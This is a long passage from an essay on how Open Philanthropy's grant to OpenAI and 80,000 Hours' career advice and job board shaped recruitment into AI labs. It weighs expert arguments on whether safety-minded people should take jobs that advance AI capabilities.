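Hoffman wrote his essay just after Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to date, to OpenAI. The foundation explained its reasons in *OpenAI general support* (2017). It would pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead.

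Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research and planning for future policy problems. 80,000 Hours and its guests similarly gave influence over a lab as a reason to join it, but few of their readers could expect a board seat like Karnofsky's.

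Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected to the seat's low price because the grant came to only about 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. If OpenAI did not need the money, he argued, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was the foundation's public support. One commenter replied that she knew of nobody who thought OpenAI more serious about safety because of the grant. Hoffman was more worried about newcomers who, a year later, would see OpenAI on the same list of grants as MIRI and assume that everyone in the field approved of it.

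Another commenter doubted that $30 million was trivial to OpenAI, since the $1 billion pledged to it might not all be in the bank. Hoffman answered that if the grant was significant, the foundation was enlarging an organisation that increased the risk.

In a later EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had reread correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up without Open Philanthropy's grant. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have had to raise money again a little before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more.

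A critic in that discussion compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a very impressive model. On those numbers, an extra $30 million raises the chance of at least one success by nearly 10 percentage points for a lab that already has $100 million, but by only about 1 point for one that has $300 million. The grant's defender thought the urn was a bad analogy because investors also pay for smaller signs of progress. Either way, the grant's effect depends heavily on how much of the pledged $1 billion OpenAI could have called on, which is a matter of record.

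It is harder to tell whether the board seat made OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy had planned informal yearly reviews and a fuller one after three years, partly to assess whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. An EA Forum member later looked for a published review and found none. The grant's defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is generally hard to show what one board member changed.

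The grant also raised a question about personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Sarah Constantin, commenting on Hoffman's first essay, wrote that this looked like nepotism from the outside. She didn't object to friends working together, but she thought Open Philanthropy should have used an impersonal standard to compare OpenAI with other safety groups.

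Open Philanthropy had explained its choice differently, saying it wanted to work closely with a company at the forefront of AI research. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates, largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, so this explanation does not fully answer Constantin's objection.

### A funder in common

Open Philanthropy was also the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. It lists six grants to the group from 2017 to 2022, totaling about $14.1 million, a little under half of what it gave OpenAI. A suspicious reader might conclude that the foundation was paying 80,000 Hours to find staff for a lab it had backed.

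The dates count against this objection. 80,000 Hours announced its AI profile in April 2016, and that December Open Philanthropy (2017) was still preparing its first grant to the group, of $1.125 million. The foundation explained the grant as support for the effective altruism community and did not mention AI or jobs at labs. It planned to follow up on hiring, fundraising and the number of career changes, and it capped the next grant at the amount the group raised from other donors. It also called some of the group's documents "salesy" and thought the group took too much credit in them for people's career changes.

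80,000 Hours writes in *Our donors* that it has not accepted donations from corporations in exchange for promotion. That is relevant to a charge that labs bought recommendations, but a foundation can influence advice without buying anything. Employees know who pays most of their salaries, and foundations tend to fund groups that already agree with them. 80,000 Hours had also adopted its three criteria for comparing problems from Open Philanthropy, so the two would probably have reached similar conclusions about AI even without the funding.

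The ties later extended to Anthropic. Karnofsky gave up the OpenAI board seat, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky had also co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and Anthropic was the only lab that Todd's career review recommended without limiting the recommendation to certain teams. In the forum version of its 2023 review of lab jobs, 80,000 Hours disclosed Karnofsky's role in founding the funder in a footnote, but did not mention the marriage.

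Readers had good reason to want to know about this, but it does not show that anyone altered the advice. Showing that would take further evidence, such as a recommendation that changed after a grant or an employee's account of pressure. The one clear change in the advice on OpenAI made it less favorable to the company. 80,000 Hours narrowed its recommendation to a few teams while it was still receiving funding from Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI had ended by then, so this is not a very demanding test of 80,000 Hours' independence.

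### What did OpenAI's staff work on?

People who objected to working at labs assumed that the labs mainly did capabilities work, which was true of OpenAI. The employee who wrote the August 2022 post estimated that about 100 of its researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Researchers made up around half the company. His impression, not based on a survey, was that only a minority of staff had joined mainly to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe).

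By his count, the share of people working on safety had grown from 5% to 7% in 2017, when Amodei reported three or four out of 55, to about 10%, or 30 alignment researchers in a company of roughly 290. But a commenter guessed that the equivalent of only about ten people worked full-time on safety, which would mean the share had fallen to about 3%.

The two disagreed mainly about which projects to count, so the headcount depended on a judgement about what makes AI safer. The employee listed InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to look things up online, as alignment research. The commenter thought both were mainly capabilities work and considered WebGPT especially harmful because it encouraged others to train AI systems to act on the internet.

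One critic claimed that people at OpenAI did not seriously consider whether projects like WebGPT would reduce the chance of extinction, or let the answer stop them. A researcher who had talked to the WebGPT team early on replied that the team had wondered about the risks, and that stronger arguments against the project would probably have stopped it. The critic agreed that this disproved the claim and corrected it.

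Another dispute was about the departures from OpenAI to Anthropic. One EA Forum commenter had been surprised to see nearly all of OpenAI's safety team leave. According to the employee, the main alignment team had seven members at the time of the split in late 2020, not counting interpretability researchers. Of those seven, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. But most of OpenAI's interpretability research had stopped after Chris Olah left.

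A commenter thought these figures were literally true but misleading. As far as this person knew, OpenAI had employed a substantial group of people who cared about safety but worked in other roles, including many engineers. They disagreed strongly with the leadership, mostly over safety, and many of them left with Amodei. The employee later regretted raising the split, because he had not been able to discuss it adequately.

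If the commenter was right, the episode is useful evidence about how much influence safety-minded staff have inside an AI lab. OpenAI had the kind of safety-minded staff outside its safety team that 80,000 Hours and some of its guests had hoped for, but they could not settle their differences with the leadership. When they left, many joined a third company building advanced AI.

The employee believed OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk, but he wanted the company to focus more on alignment and guessed, if forced to choose, that it should slow its capabilities work. He still called it a great place to reduce the risk and named seven teams doing useful work. 80,000 Hours also recommended the security and policy research teams on his list, but it did not name the teams working on reinforcement learning and on the human data used in training.

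He expected OpenAI's leaders to change course if they saw clear evidence that they were wrong. A critic replied that such evidence might come too late, because a dangerous system could look fine in training and go wrong only once it was powerful. Another participant doubted that there would be no warning signs at all, a disagreement that facts about OpenAI could not settle.

### Should the community shun people who work at labs?

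One EA Forum commenter asked readers not to work at OpenAI or DeepMind at all, arguing that few jobs caused as much harm. The commenter had heard only negative things about people in non-safety roles who had tried to make these organisations safer.

In 2022 another forum member wrote that they kept meeting capabilities researchers and people who sold AI products in effective altruist circles. They asked why the community treated this work as normal if it believed the work endangered everyone. The writer thought the community would probably ostracise a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and the AI work seemed worse to them. They held 80,000 Hours partly responsible because its job board advertised ordinary jobs at OpenAI.

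Some people answered with the same arguments about skills and replaceability that 80,000 Hours had used. One person added that concerned researchers had already built safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that ostracising them "would be a huge error". The critic accepted that having people inside the labs might help, but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning researcher on the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons.

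The critic also wanted to know how many people who planned to switch to safety work actually did, and suspected that most did not. Someone could have answered this by following a group of recruits for several years.

The critic summed up one defence of tolerance as the claim that one new safety researcher might be worth five new capabilities researchers. Wiblin's figures from 2017 support that, since one recruit would add about 1% to safety work, while five would add only 0.05% to the capabilities work of perhaps 10,000 people. But one commenter on OpenAI in 2022 guessed that its average researcher did about 100 times as much to bring advanced AI closer as researchers at most AI organisations. On that guess, five people at OpenAI would count as 500 elsewhere and add 5%. A 1% increase in safety work may matter more or less than a 1% increase in capabilities work, but the trade looks much worse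 if all five go to OpenAI.

Others doubted that shunning people would work, because the safety community was much smaller than the capabilities community and researchers who felt attacked might turn against safety work. The critic replied that people care about their standing among friends even when the group is small, and gave their own veganism as an example. Some participants preferred to tell capabilities researchers frankly that their work was harmful while staying on good terms with them.

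The critic then suggested a compromise based on their own cryptocurrency investment group, whose members had committed to donate everything they made above $2 million after tax to effective altruist causes. People who took capabilities jobs for good reasons could make an equally specific commitment in advance. The critic did not know what it should be. One possibility would be a date for moving to safety work, since friends could easily see whether the person had kept to it.

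One participant had defended a charitable attitude because capabilities work, whatever harm it did, was among the most valuable ways to build skills. When asked about this four years later, the participant wrote that the critic had been "significantly closer to the correct position" and that both of them should first have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research.

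*Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* makes a narrower case against criticising individuals, on the grounds that outsiders seldom know why someone took a job. The person may want the salary, or may sincerely believe that their own work does good even if the lab does harm. The essay accepts criticism of organisations, so its argument does not rule out criticising 80,000 Hours.

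### Was it right to send newcomers there?

In her 2017 comments, Constantin objected to the career advice as well as the grant, although she did not mention 80,000 Hours. She thought OpenAI's prominence would make people believe that AI safety was basically ordinary machine learning, and that they could take a PhD, join a large research group, and move in and out of safety work without harming their careers. She called this idea "dangerously seductive" because people want to believe they can solve the most important problems without giving up professional success. She expected the real problem to require entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science.

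Christiano answered that researchers should try the easier approaches thoroughly before rallying everyone behind a very hard one. He gave his own approach about a 50% chance of working, and said that MIRI's researchers thought it obviously would not. Labs later hired machine learning engineers for safety teams, so the career path Constantin doubted did exist. The number of people hired is not evidence for or against her prediction that such work would not be enough to control much more powerful systems.

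Another objection came from a guest on 80,000 Hours' own podcast. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, supported the growth of AI safety as a field. But he wanted people to analyse the arguments much more thoroughly before he would feel comfortable urging someone to leave other good work for it. This objection applies more to an adviser than to someone who has already studied the arguments and found them convincing. A reader who gives up a promising career in global health because of a ranking is relying on 80,000 Hours to have done that analysis.

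*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a later complaint that readers who found a lab vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board could click straight through to the lab's application page without learning of any concerns about working there. Even well-informed people disagreed about whether jobs that advanced AI capabilities were worth taking, and 80,000 Hours eventually asked a group of them and published their answers anonymously.

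## What did the experts it consulted say about jobs that advance AI capabilities?

In October 2022, 80,000 Hours published a range of answers from experts it had consulted on whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that make AI systems more capable, or avoid them. Its own advice on this was unsettled. Some of the experts encouraged junior engineers to apply. One told readers to make sure their work did not contribute to humanity's destruction, or else not to work.

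For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours wrote to the 22 people it thought best informed on the question, knowing that they held a range of views. The article came out in the week covered by *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022), a digest of posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, which names Benjamin Hilton as the article's author. Hilton was a research analyst at the group and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, a former policy adviser in the British civil service. The article had ten answers according to the digest and now has 11, so 80,000 Hours must have added one later, probably the one now numbered 11, because nothing in the digest matches it.

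80,000 Hours published the experts' answers in full with only minor edits, and withheld their names. It warned that some of the advice might contradict its own. Anonymity made it easier for the experts to criticise their own or a friend's employer, but it also meant readers could not tell whether an expert owned shares in a lab or had resigned from it in protest.

Of the 22 people 80,000 Hours invited, 11 answered. It thought their answers probably represented the range of views in the whole group reasonably well. The answers do not show how common each view was, because 80,000 Hours had picked the 22 partly for variety, and a different selection could have changed the balance. They are therefore more useful for their arguments than for a count of who held each view.

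80,000 Hours did not sort the answers into camps, so the grouping in this table is an interpretation.

| Expert | Leaning | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Largely favourable | One person adds very little to capabilities |
| 10 | Largely favourable | Speak up at work, and stay able to leave |
| 11 | Largely favourable | The person must improve good faith between labs |
| 1 | Depends on the job | Good for junior technical staff, bad for people who raise money or hype |
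| 2 | Depends on the job | Some safety research needs capabilities work |
| 4 | Depends on the job | Guard against a gradual change of views |
| 6 | Depends on the job | Avoid work on the bottlenecks to general AI |
| 7 | Depends on the job | Needs a big payoff of another kind |
| 3 | Largely opposed | It uses up time that safety research needs |
| 5 | Largely opposed | Acceptable only at secretive companies behind the frontier |
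| 9 | Largely opposed | Talented people should work on safety |

The forum digest sorted the first ten answers slightly differently, with two mostly in favour, four that depended on the job, three mostly against and one strongly against. It probably counted Expert 7 among the opponents. In a single sentence, Expert 7 allowed for some capabilities research but told readers to be sceptical by default, so either reading is fair.

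### Junior engineers and senior fundraisers

Expert 1 wished that AI labs would slow down somewhat, but advised people early in their careers to take a technical job at a lab if it interested and suited them more than their other options. The expert thought that what a junior engineer learned would probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities did harm, even if capabilities work was fairly harmful overall. Expert 1 would probably have answered differently if they had been highly confident that advancing capabilities was extremely bad, especially if a month of capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good.

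Recruits could also ask to join the lab's safety team, or try to shift an ordinary job towards safety projects. Expert 1 expected this to work a reasonable fraction of the time.

Expert 1 was much more negative about certain senior jobs. Someone who raises money for a lab, or creates excitement about its results through publicity, may advance capabilities a great deal while learning little that a safety project could use. The expert thought such jobs were probably bad unless the person really trusted the lab's values and its views on safety. This is awkward for 80,000 Hours' 2020 list of promising careers, which included non-technical roles at leading labs without separating publicity or fundraising from the rest. A communications officer might hope to explain safety research to the public, but usually has to promote new models too.

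Knowing nothing else about a reader, Expert 4 would favour taking a capabilities job to build skills, provided the reader took precautions against being changed by it. If the reader planned to lobby colleagues to work on AI risk, Expert 4 favoured the job only if it was very senior.

### Work on the bottlenecks to general AI

Expert 6 thought people could tell little about whether a project was good or bad from the fact that it was capabilities work. Its effects depended much more on whether it removed a bottleneck to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The biggest category of bottleneck work was making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. Researchers do this by improving model designs, training methods and hardware, or by using less precise numbers so that each calculation takes less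 computing power.

Expert 6 suggested asking six questions about a project:

1. Does it bring AGI closer directly? The effect is smaller if others are already doing very similar work, or if the result suits only today's hardware and models.
2. Does it encourage other people to work on the bottlenecks or spend more on large models? Some results may instead draw people into alignment.
3. Does it change how fast AI improves around the time AGI arrives?
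4. Does it affect the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, or that people misuse them?
5. Does it make new alignment research possible, or produce models that can help with the research?
6. Who will use the work, and how much of it will the team disclose?

The fourth question is relevant to the dispute over how to classify InstructGPT. Expert 6 thought that aligning a language model could also count as capabilities work, because it makes the model more useful. But it does not much improve the underlying model's understanding of the world, which the expert described as a key driver of the danger. The sixth question is relevant to limiting harm, since a team can keep a risky method to itself. But Expert 6 warned that such safeguards can fail, and that secrecy also keeps other alignment researchers from using the work.

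Expert 6 advised people to avoid bottleneck work unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or comes with careful safeguards, "even if there is a learning or career upside". If a project is meant to help alignment but also affects a bottleneck, they should discuss it with others first. The expert expected most of these discussions to end with the project going ahead, because one project that is not trying to speed up AI adds little to the many that are. The expert also said that students did not need to worry and that most academic machine learning did not count as bottleneck work.

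Experts 1 and 6 could give the same person different advice. Suppose a lab offers a graduate a junior job making its largest training runs cheaper. Expert 1's general advice favours accepting, because a junior employee learns a lot and contributes little. Expert 6 would advise against it, however much the graduate might learn, unless the work clearly helped alignment or the lab handled it carefully. Hilton's review of software engineering, published earlier in 2022, had used similar savings at Anthropic to show how valuable a good engineer could be. By Expert 6's test, those savings are among the riskiest contributions an engineer can make, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how the lab uses the cheaper training.

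Experts 2 and 8 thought that people who avoided everything resembling capabilities work would neglect parts of safety. Expert 2 gave the example of amplification, in which a person uses copies of an AI system to help answer questions too hard to answer alone, and researchers then train the system on the results. The method is meant to let people supervise systems on tasks they could not judge unaided, but it also makes the systems better at those tasks. Expert 2 thought, without high confidence, that it was worth pursuing because a complete solution to the safety problem would include research that advances both safety and capabilities.

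Expert 8 said that the field of AI safety had already expanded. Several years earlier, many people had considered interpretability and the alignment of existing models marginal, but by 2022 many saw them as valuable long-term bets. The expert predicted the same shift for areas that still looked like capabilities work, such as security, robustness (how reliably a system copes with unusual conditions) and systems that keep learning after training. For that reason, the expert thought some people worried about AI should start building careers in those areas then. Expert 8 added that even a pure gain in safety could be dangerous, because it might hide signs of a later problem or lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

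This argument is a good one for a varied field, because nobody knows which areas will turn out to matter, but it is a weak justification for any particular job. Almost any engineer could claim that their specialty might one day help safety. Expert 5 warned against falling for "paper-thin excuses about far-flung dreams of alignment relevance". Expert 9 wrote that much promising alignment work also advances capabilities, but that capabilities work seldom helps alignment, and then only by accident.

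### Problems that take years to solve

Expert 3 objected mainly that capabilities work leaves less time for alignment research. Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the result of the one before. A medical trial with a five-year follow-up takes five years, however many doctors join it. If parts of alignment are like this, hiring more safety researchers later cannot make up for years lost now.

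The expert accepted that some alignment work would become much easier once researchers had an AGI to study. But suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI and 10 years with one, and humanity has only 5 years after AGI arrives before somebody destroys everything. Researchers could solve half the problem in those 5 years, but they would need to have spent 10 years solving the other half before AGI arrived.

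If AGI was 12 years away, safety researchers would finish with a little time to spare. If capabilities researchers brought it forward to 9 years, safety researchers would solve 45% of the problem before it arrived and 50% afterwards, leaving 5% unsolved when time ran out. Expert 3 supplied only the figures of 20, 10 and 5 years, and the rest of the calculation assumes that progress before and after AGI can be added together. On these assumptions, a small delay could determine whether researchers solve the problem in time. If people had 10 safe years with AGI, they could solve the whole problem in that time, and an earlier arrival would do no harm in this respect.

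Expert 3 expected the time to be short because people would not coordinate well enough to stop the most wrongly optimistic group from releasing a dangerous system. For the same reason, the expert gave little weight to how a concerned employee might influence colleagues. The expert also thought that joining weakened the message conscientious people could send by refusing capabilities work until alignment had caught up.

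Other experts doubted that faster progress was so harmful, or thought it might have some benefits. Expert 6 described a possible "spending overhang", in which companies spend little on large models for years, then someone increases spending very quickly and moves from modest systems to AGI with little warning. If spending has already risen, it may grow more slowly around the time AGI arrives, giving researchers and governments longer to work with systems that are nearly as capable. Expert 6 thought this benefit was limited, because raising spending usually involves some bottleneck work, and some alignment research does not need the most capable models.

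Expert 4 listed both good and bad effects of AGI coming sooner. There would be less time for research on alignment and governance, and for concerned employees to rise to positions of influence. But fewer organisations may be building AGI at the critical moment, which the expert thought would help. There would also be less time for relations between countries to change, for better or worse. Expert 4 thought the good and bad effects were similar in size and that nobody should be confident about which were larger. Expert 8 did not think that shortening the timetable in 2022 reduced safety much, compared with the benefit of having concerned people well placed nearer the critical period.

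Much of this disagreement is about whether safety research needs stronger models. Theoretical work can start now and loses useful years if AGI comes sooner, but research on using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' work may have to wait until the systems are good enough. Expert 6 noted that researchers also disagreed about how far ahead of AGI they could usefully study models that develop unintended goals. Expert 9 knew the argument that better models would allow better experiments, but thought people who sped up AI for that reason were being "extremely irresponsible", and said the same of people who sped up a favoured lab so that it would reach AGI first.

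Experts 3 and 5 cared a great deal about secrecy. Expert 5 objected to publishing advances in capabilities, releasing models and code, and doing anything that made AI companies look exciting or profitable enough to attract more people. By that standard, OpenAI had done harm with GPT-3, which one of its employees thought had made the field more competitive. Expert 5 advised readers to find a company that would not advance the frontier, get a clear statement that its research would always be closed, and avoid colleagues who would be unhappy about not publishing.

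Expert 3 would accept some capabilities research by a team that worked strictly in private, understood the dangers, and could recognise an unsafe system and refrain from using it. But the expert expected most teams that promised future secrecy to keep publishing until it was too late, perhaps arguing that they could not otherwise hire the best people. An applicant can check some of this from what a lab has already published, but will find it much harder to tell whether the lab would recognise a dangerous system.

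### One researcher among 6,000

Expert 8 tried to estimate how much one person could speed up AI. About 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so adding one more would increase the number by about 0.017%. The expert thought the benefits of having a concerned person learn from other fields, and perhaps shape how an organisation behaved, were likely to be much larger. Companies were already spending billions of dollars on capabilities and would do so whether or not 80,000 Hours sent them anyone. Expert 8 did not extend this reasoning to whole labs or large funders, whose decisions affect much more than one job.

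The estimate treats every author as equally productive. Expert 9 thought that AI talent was extremely concentrated, with the best researchers and engineers each accounting for a large amount of the total progress. Neither expert calculated how this would change the figure of 1/6,000, but the effect could be large.

Suppose that the top 1% of the 6,000 researchers, or 60 people, produce half of all progress. Suppose also that AGI would otherwise be ten years away, and that a new person works on capabilities for the whole period.

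| New researcher | Addition to yearly progress | AGI arrives sooner by about |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 6,000 | 1/6,000 | 15 hours |
| One of the other 5,940 | 1/11,880 | 7 hours |
| One of the top 60 | 1/120 | 1 month |
| Has a 10% chance of being in the top 60 | 1/1,100 | 3 days |

A top researcher would contribute 50 times Expert 8's average, and almost everyone else about half that average. Expert 8 could therefore be roughly right about most readers, and Expert 9 right about a few. People seldom know early on which group they will be in, so the last row is the most relevant to a career adviser, especially one looking for unusually able people.

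The number 6,000 is uncertain too. If most academic research does not affect the bottlenecks to AGI, as Expert 6 believed, the relevant group is smaller than the conference. If 600 people worked on the bottlenecks, each would add 1/600 on average. But NeurIPS authors were only part of the field, and counting engineers who never published there would make each person's share smaller. The table also doesn't account for replaceability, so it probably overstates the harm of accepting a job.

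Even with a good estimate of the speed-up, someone would still have to compare it with the benefits, and Expert 8 gave no figure for those. Expert 9 claimed that a talented person who chose safety over capabilities had "double the amount of impact", by gaining time and advancing alignment at once. But the impact doubles only if the two effects are equally large. Avoiding capabilities work that would have brought AGI forward by 15 hours adds very little to the value of a career in safety, but if the work would have brought AGI forward by a month, the time gained might be as important as the person's safety research.

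### Good faith between labs

Expert 11 believed that, of the things people could influence, existential risk depended most on whether the first two to five labs to develop transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) could deal with each other and the public in good faith. These labs would need enough trust to agree on and enforce rules to keep many smaller labs from doing something rash with the technology, including rash attempts to reduce the risk.

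Expert 11 therefore thought a capabilities job at a large lab was probably worth taking if the person could improve those relationships significantly. If Lab A fears that Lab B will turn against it should Lab B get transformative AI first, an employee makes a "1% good-faith-contribution" by lowering Lab A's estimate of that probability by 1% without deceiving anyone. The expert thought that this was about enough to justify the job, that 0.1% might be too little, and that 10% was more than enough.

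This is the most exact condition in the survey and perhaps the hardest to apply. The expert did not specify whether a probability that Lab A put at 40%, for example, should fall to 39% or to 39.6%. Labs do not publish such estimates, and an employee would have trouble proving that a friendship with someone at another lab had changed one. Expert 11 told people to stay out of capabilities research altogether if they could not judge such relationships well enough, which would rule out many of the junior engineers whom Expert 1 encouraged.

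The expert also considered what an employee should do if they had an idea that would bring AGI six months closer. Telling the employer would probably do more harm than good, but the employee could keep quiet, so the chance of having such an idea was not a reason to refuse the job. However, an employer that later found out might trust its staff less, which would damage the good faith that had justified taking the job. The employee would also have an incentive to share the idea, since it could make their career.

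Expert 11 thought basic capabilities work at a small lab was probably fine, as long as it did not advance the state of the art or help anyone evade the larger labs' attempts to stop dangerous technology from spreading. For example, the expert advised against copying GPT-4 and releasing it in a way that bypassed OpenAI's precautions. Expert 5 also preferred companies behind the frontier, but because their research would speed up the field less.

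### Value drift

Several experts warned that working at a lab might change someone more than they would change the lab. Effective altruists call this value drift, meaning that someone's surroundings change their aims or beliefs without an argument they would have accepted before.

Expert 4 imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn machine learning, befriends the researchers and comes to admire what the systems can do. A few years later, this person says the risk from AI is exaggerated, though they have never heard an argument for that view that would have convinced them at the start. The expert would not have been surprised to hear such a story. To guard against this, Expert 4 wanted anyone in a capabilities job to keep friends who worried about existential risk from AI and to continue reading new work on the subject. The expert advised people who would not do this against taking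 a capabilities job to build skills.

Expert 1 had noticed that people at labs focused on capabilities tended to believe alignment would be fairly easy, and guessed that this was largely because they wanted it to be true and their colleagues thought so. But Expert 1 wrote that they "have or develop" this view, so some may have held it before they joined. People who already expect alignment to be easy may be more willing to work at a lab. None of the experts cited a study that asked the same recruits what they believed before they started and again several years later, which would be needed to tell whether the labs changed their views.

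Not every change of mind is value drift, since someone inside a lab may learn something that gives them a good reason to worry less. Expert 4's test was whether the argument would have persuaded the person before they joined, but after several years among new colleagues, people may misremember what they used to find persuasive. Friends outside the lab can help because they knew the person earlier and do not depend on the same employer.

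Expert 1 recommended spending part of a career inside labs and part outside, for example at a university or at nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center or Redwood Research, because each setting offers a perspective that the other lacks. The expert warned that a comfortable employee might keep getting promoted and never get round to the most important safety work.

Expert 10 was less worried about the harm one engineer could do, but gave similar advice about leaving. The expert said employees should avoid any financial or psychological situation that made it too hard to move to a job focused more purely on doing good, and should keep asking themselves whether they could still move. A mortgage that only a lab salary can cover makes leaving harder, even for someone whose opinions have not changed.

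Expert 10 wanted employees, for as long as they stayed, to spend at least 95% of their time doing the job well. They could use the remaining 5%, about two hours in a 40-hour week, to find out why the company acted as it did and to speak up when they were uncomfortable. The expert thought criticism carried far more weight when it came from someone who performed well, and that people who were doing badly should concentrate on improving, or leave, before debating company strategy.

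In a capabilities job, though, doing the 95% well means making AI systems more powerful. The employee adds to the danger from the first good week of work but is listened to only later. Expert 10's advice works if the employee is still worried by then and the company changes something important because of what they say.

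## How did the advice change as concern about speeding up AI grew?

In 2022, 80,000 Hours warned engineers in general terms that they might speed up AI by accident. By June 2023 it was naming kinds of lab jobs that readers should refuse unless they strongly trusted the lab. But in May 2023 its job board was advertising kinds of OpenAI jobs that it had left out a year earlier.

### The August 2022 profile

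In August 2022, Hilton announced the new problem profile on AI, calling it the group's longest and most in-depth. It mainly set out his own views, though Arden Koehler, who ran the website, and Howie Lempel, the chief executive, broadly agreed with its conclusions. His main figures can be compared with Wiblin's from 2017.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk within 100 years | 1% to 10%, for a "serious catastrophe" | About 10%, for an existential catastrophe |
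| Yearly spending on reducing the risk | About $10 million | About $50 million (in 2020) |
| People working on it directly | Fewer than 100 | About 300 |
| Spending on capabilities | Over 100 times as much | Billions of dollars |

The risk estimate rose more than it appears to in the table, because an existential catastrophe is a narrower category than a serious one. Hilton was very unsure of the figure. He knew of experts who put the risk as low as 0.5% and others who put it far above 50%, and said he was open to either being right.

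Hilton was also unsure of the headcount, and gave a 90% interval from about 100 people to about 1,500. When a reader asked how there could still be only 300 after so many years of effort, he explained that he had left out people who were still building skills for a safety career. The 300 therefore excluded anyone who had taken a capabilities job for that purpose, so the figure doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours' advice about career capital was working.

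These numbers do not explain why the advice became more cautious. Safety work had grown, but so had spending on capabilities, which was still far larger. At most, the growth of the safety field weakened one argument for tolerating capabilities jobs, which was that people in them might later move to safety. One such person adds 1% to the work of a field of 100, but only a third of that to a field of 300.

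In 2017, Wiblin called DeepMind and OpenAI good places to work without distinguishing their safety jobs from the rest. In his 2022 summary of the profile, Hilton recommended technical, strategy and policy research, along with supporting work such as operations, journalism and earning to give. He did not mention there that a job at a lab might add to the danger, but he did in his career review of software engineering that year. By then 80,000 Hours was telling engineers about the possible harm, but not yet which jobs to turn down. In October it published its survey of experts, some of whom were far more specific.

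### What the job board listed

A job board mostly shows a title, an employer and a link, so it has less room than a career review to explain doubts about a job. According to 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, an undated advertisement for someone to run the board, the group listed both the most impactful jobs it knew of and jobs that would build career capital for later. A job at an AI lab could therefore qualify for its career capital even if the work did nothing for safety.

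On 30 April 2022, *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs* (Becker, 2022) collected vacancies for engineers, designers and data scientists, including eight at Anthropic and at least 11 at OpenAI. This reader's spreadsheet is the best dated record of which lab jobs 80,000 Hours chose. Four years earlier, Becker had left a conference thinking that software engineers were useful to effective altruism only as donors.

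Some readers objected that a number of these jobs probably did more harm than good. Becker responded by adding a warning to the spreadsheet and marking which of the OpenAI vacancies were also on 80,000 Hours' job board. Two were on the board, one for a research engineer and one for a senior research or software engineer. At least nine were not, including those for a product manager, a machine learning engineer, an IT engineer, a full-stack software engineer and a billing engineer.

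So 80,000 Hours was leaving out most of OpenAI's technical vacancies that spring. Neither of the two jobs it listed had "safety" in the title, and it left out OpenAI's head of trust and safety operations, so it was not choosing by title. That omission was reasonable, because "trust and safety" at a technology company usually means stopping customers from misusing the product. But a research engineer at OpenAI could work on either safety or capabilities, and readers could not tell which from the title.

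A year later, the group seemed less selective about the lab jobs it listed. In May 2023 a critic complained to the staff about lab vacancies they had filed under AI safety. Two were at OpenAI, one for a full-stack engineer and one for an IT support engineer who would look after the company's Macs, local network and audio-visual equipment. At Anthropic, the critic objected to vacancies for a technical product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian", who would test and document good ways for customers to use the company's models.

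Becker had marked OpenAI's IT engineer and full-stack engineer jobs as missing from the board in 2022. The later vacancies may have differed from the earlier ones, and two snapshots are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that 80,000 Hours had not tightened its listings while its articles were becoming more careful. After the complaint, it removed the full-stack job because the work now looked more focused on capabilities than in the posting it first saw. Nine months later, the critic reported that little else had changed.

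#### Did applicants know why a job was there?

80,000 Hours did give some warning. A line at the top of its job board explained that some jobs addressed pressing problems directly while others might build career capital. Its FAQ also explained why it advertised jobs at organisations that some readers considered harmful. It said people could learn useful skills there or improve the organisation from the inside.

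Many readers did not know that the 80,000 Hours job board listed two kinds of job with no way to tell them apart. Before September 2023, a software developer critical of the board polled effective altruists on Twitter about this. Of the 140 people who voted, 55% had not known and thought it was important. About 15% chose another answer that also meant they had not known, bringing the total to roughly 70%. The developer's followers were not a random sample of the board's users, but they were probably more familiar with 80,000 Hours than the average visitor.

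The developer thought it could sometimes be right to take a harmful job to do good later, but not to send someone else into one without telling them. Suppose 80,000 Hours lists an engineering job because a thoughtful person might make the lab more careful. The lab's advertisement will not mention that reason. An engineer who applies without knowing it will help the lab do what it was already doing, which defeats the purpose of listing the job.

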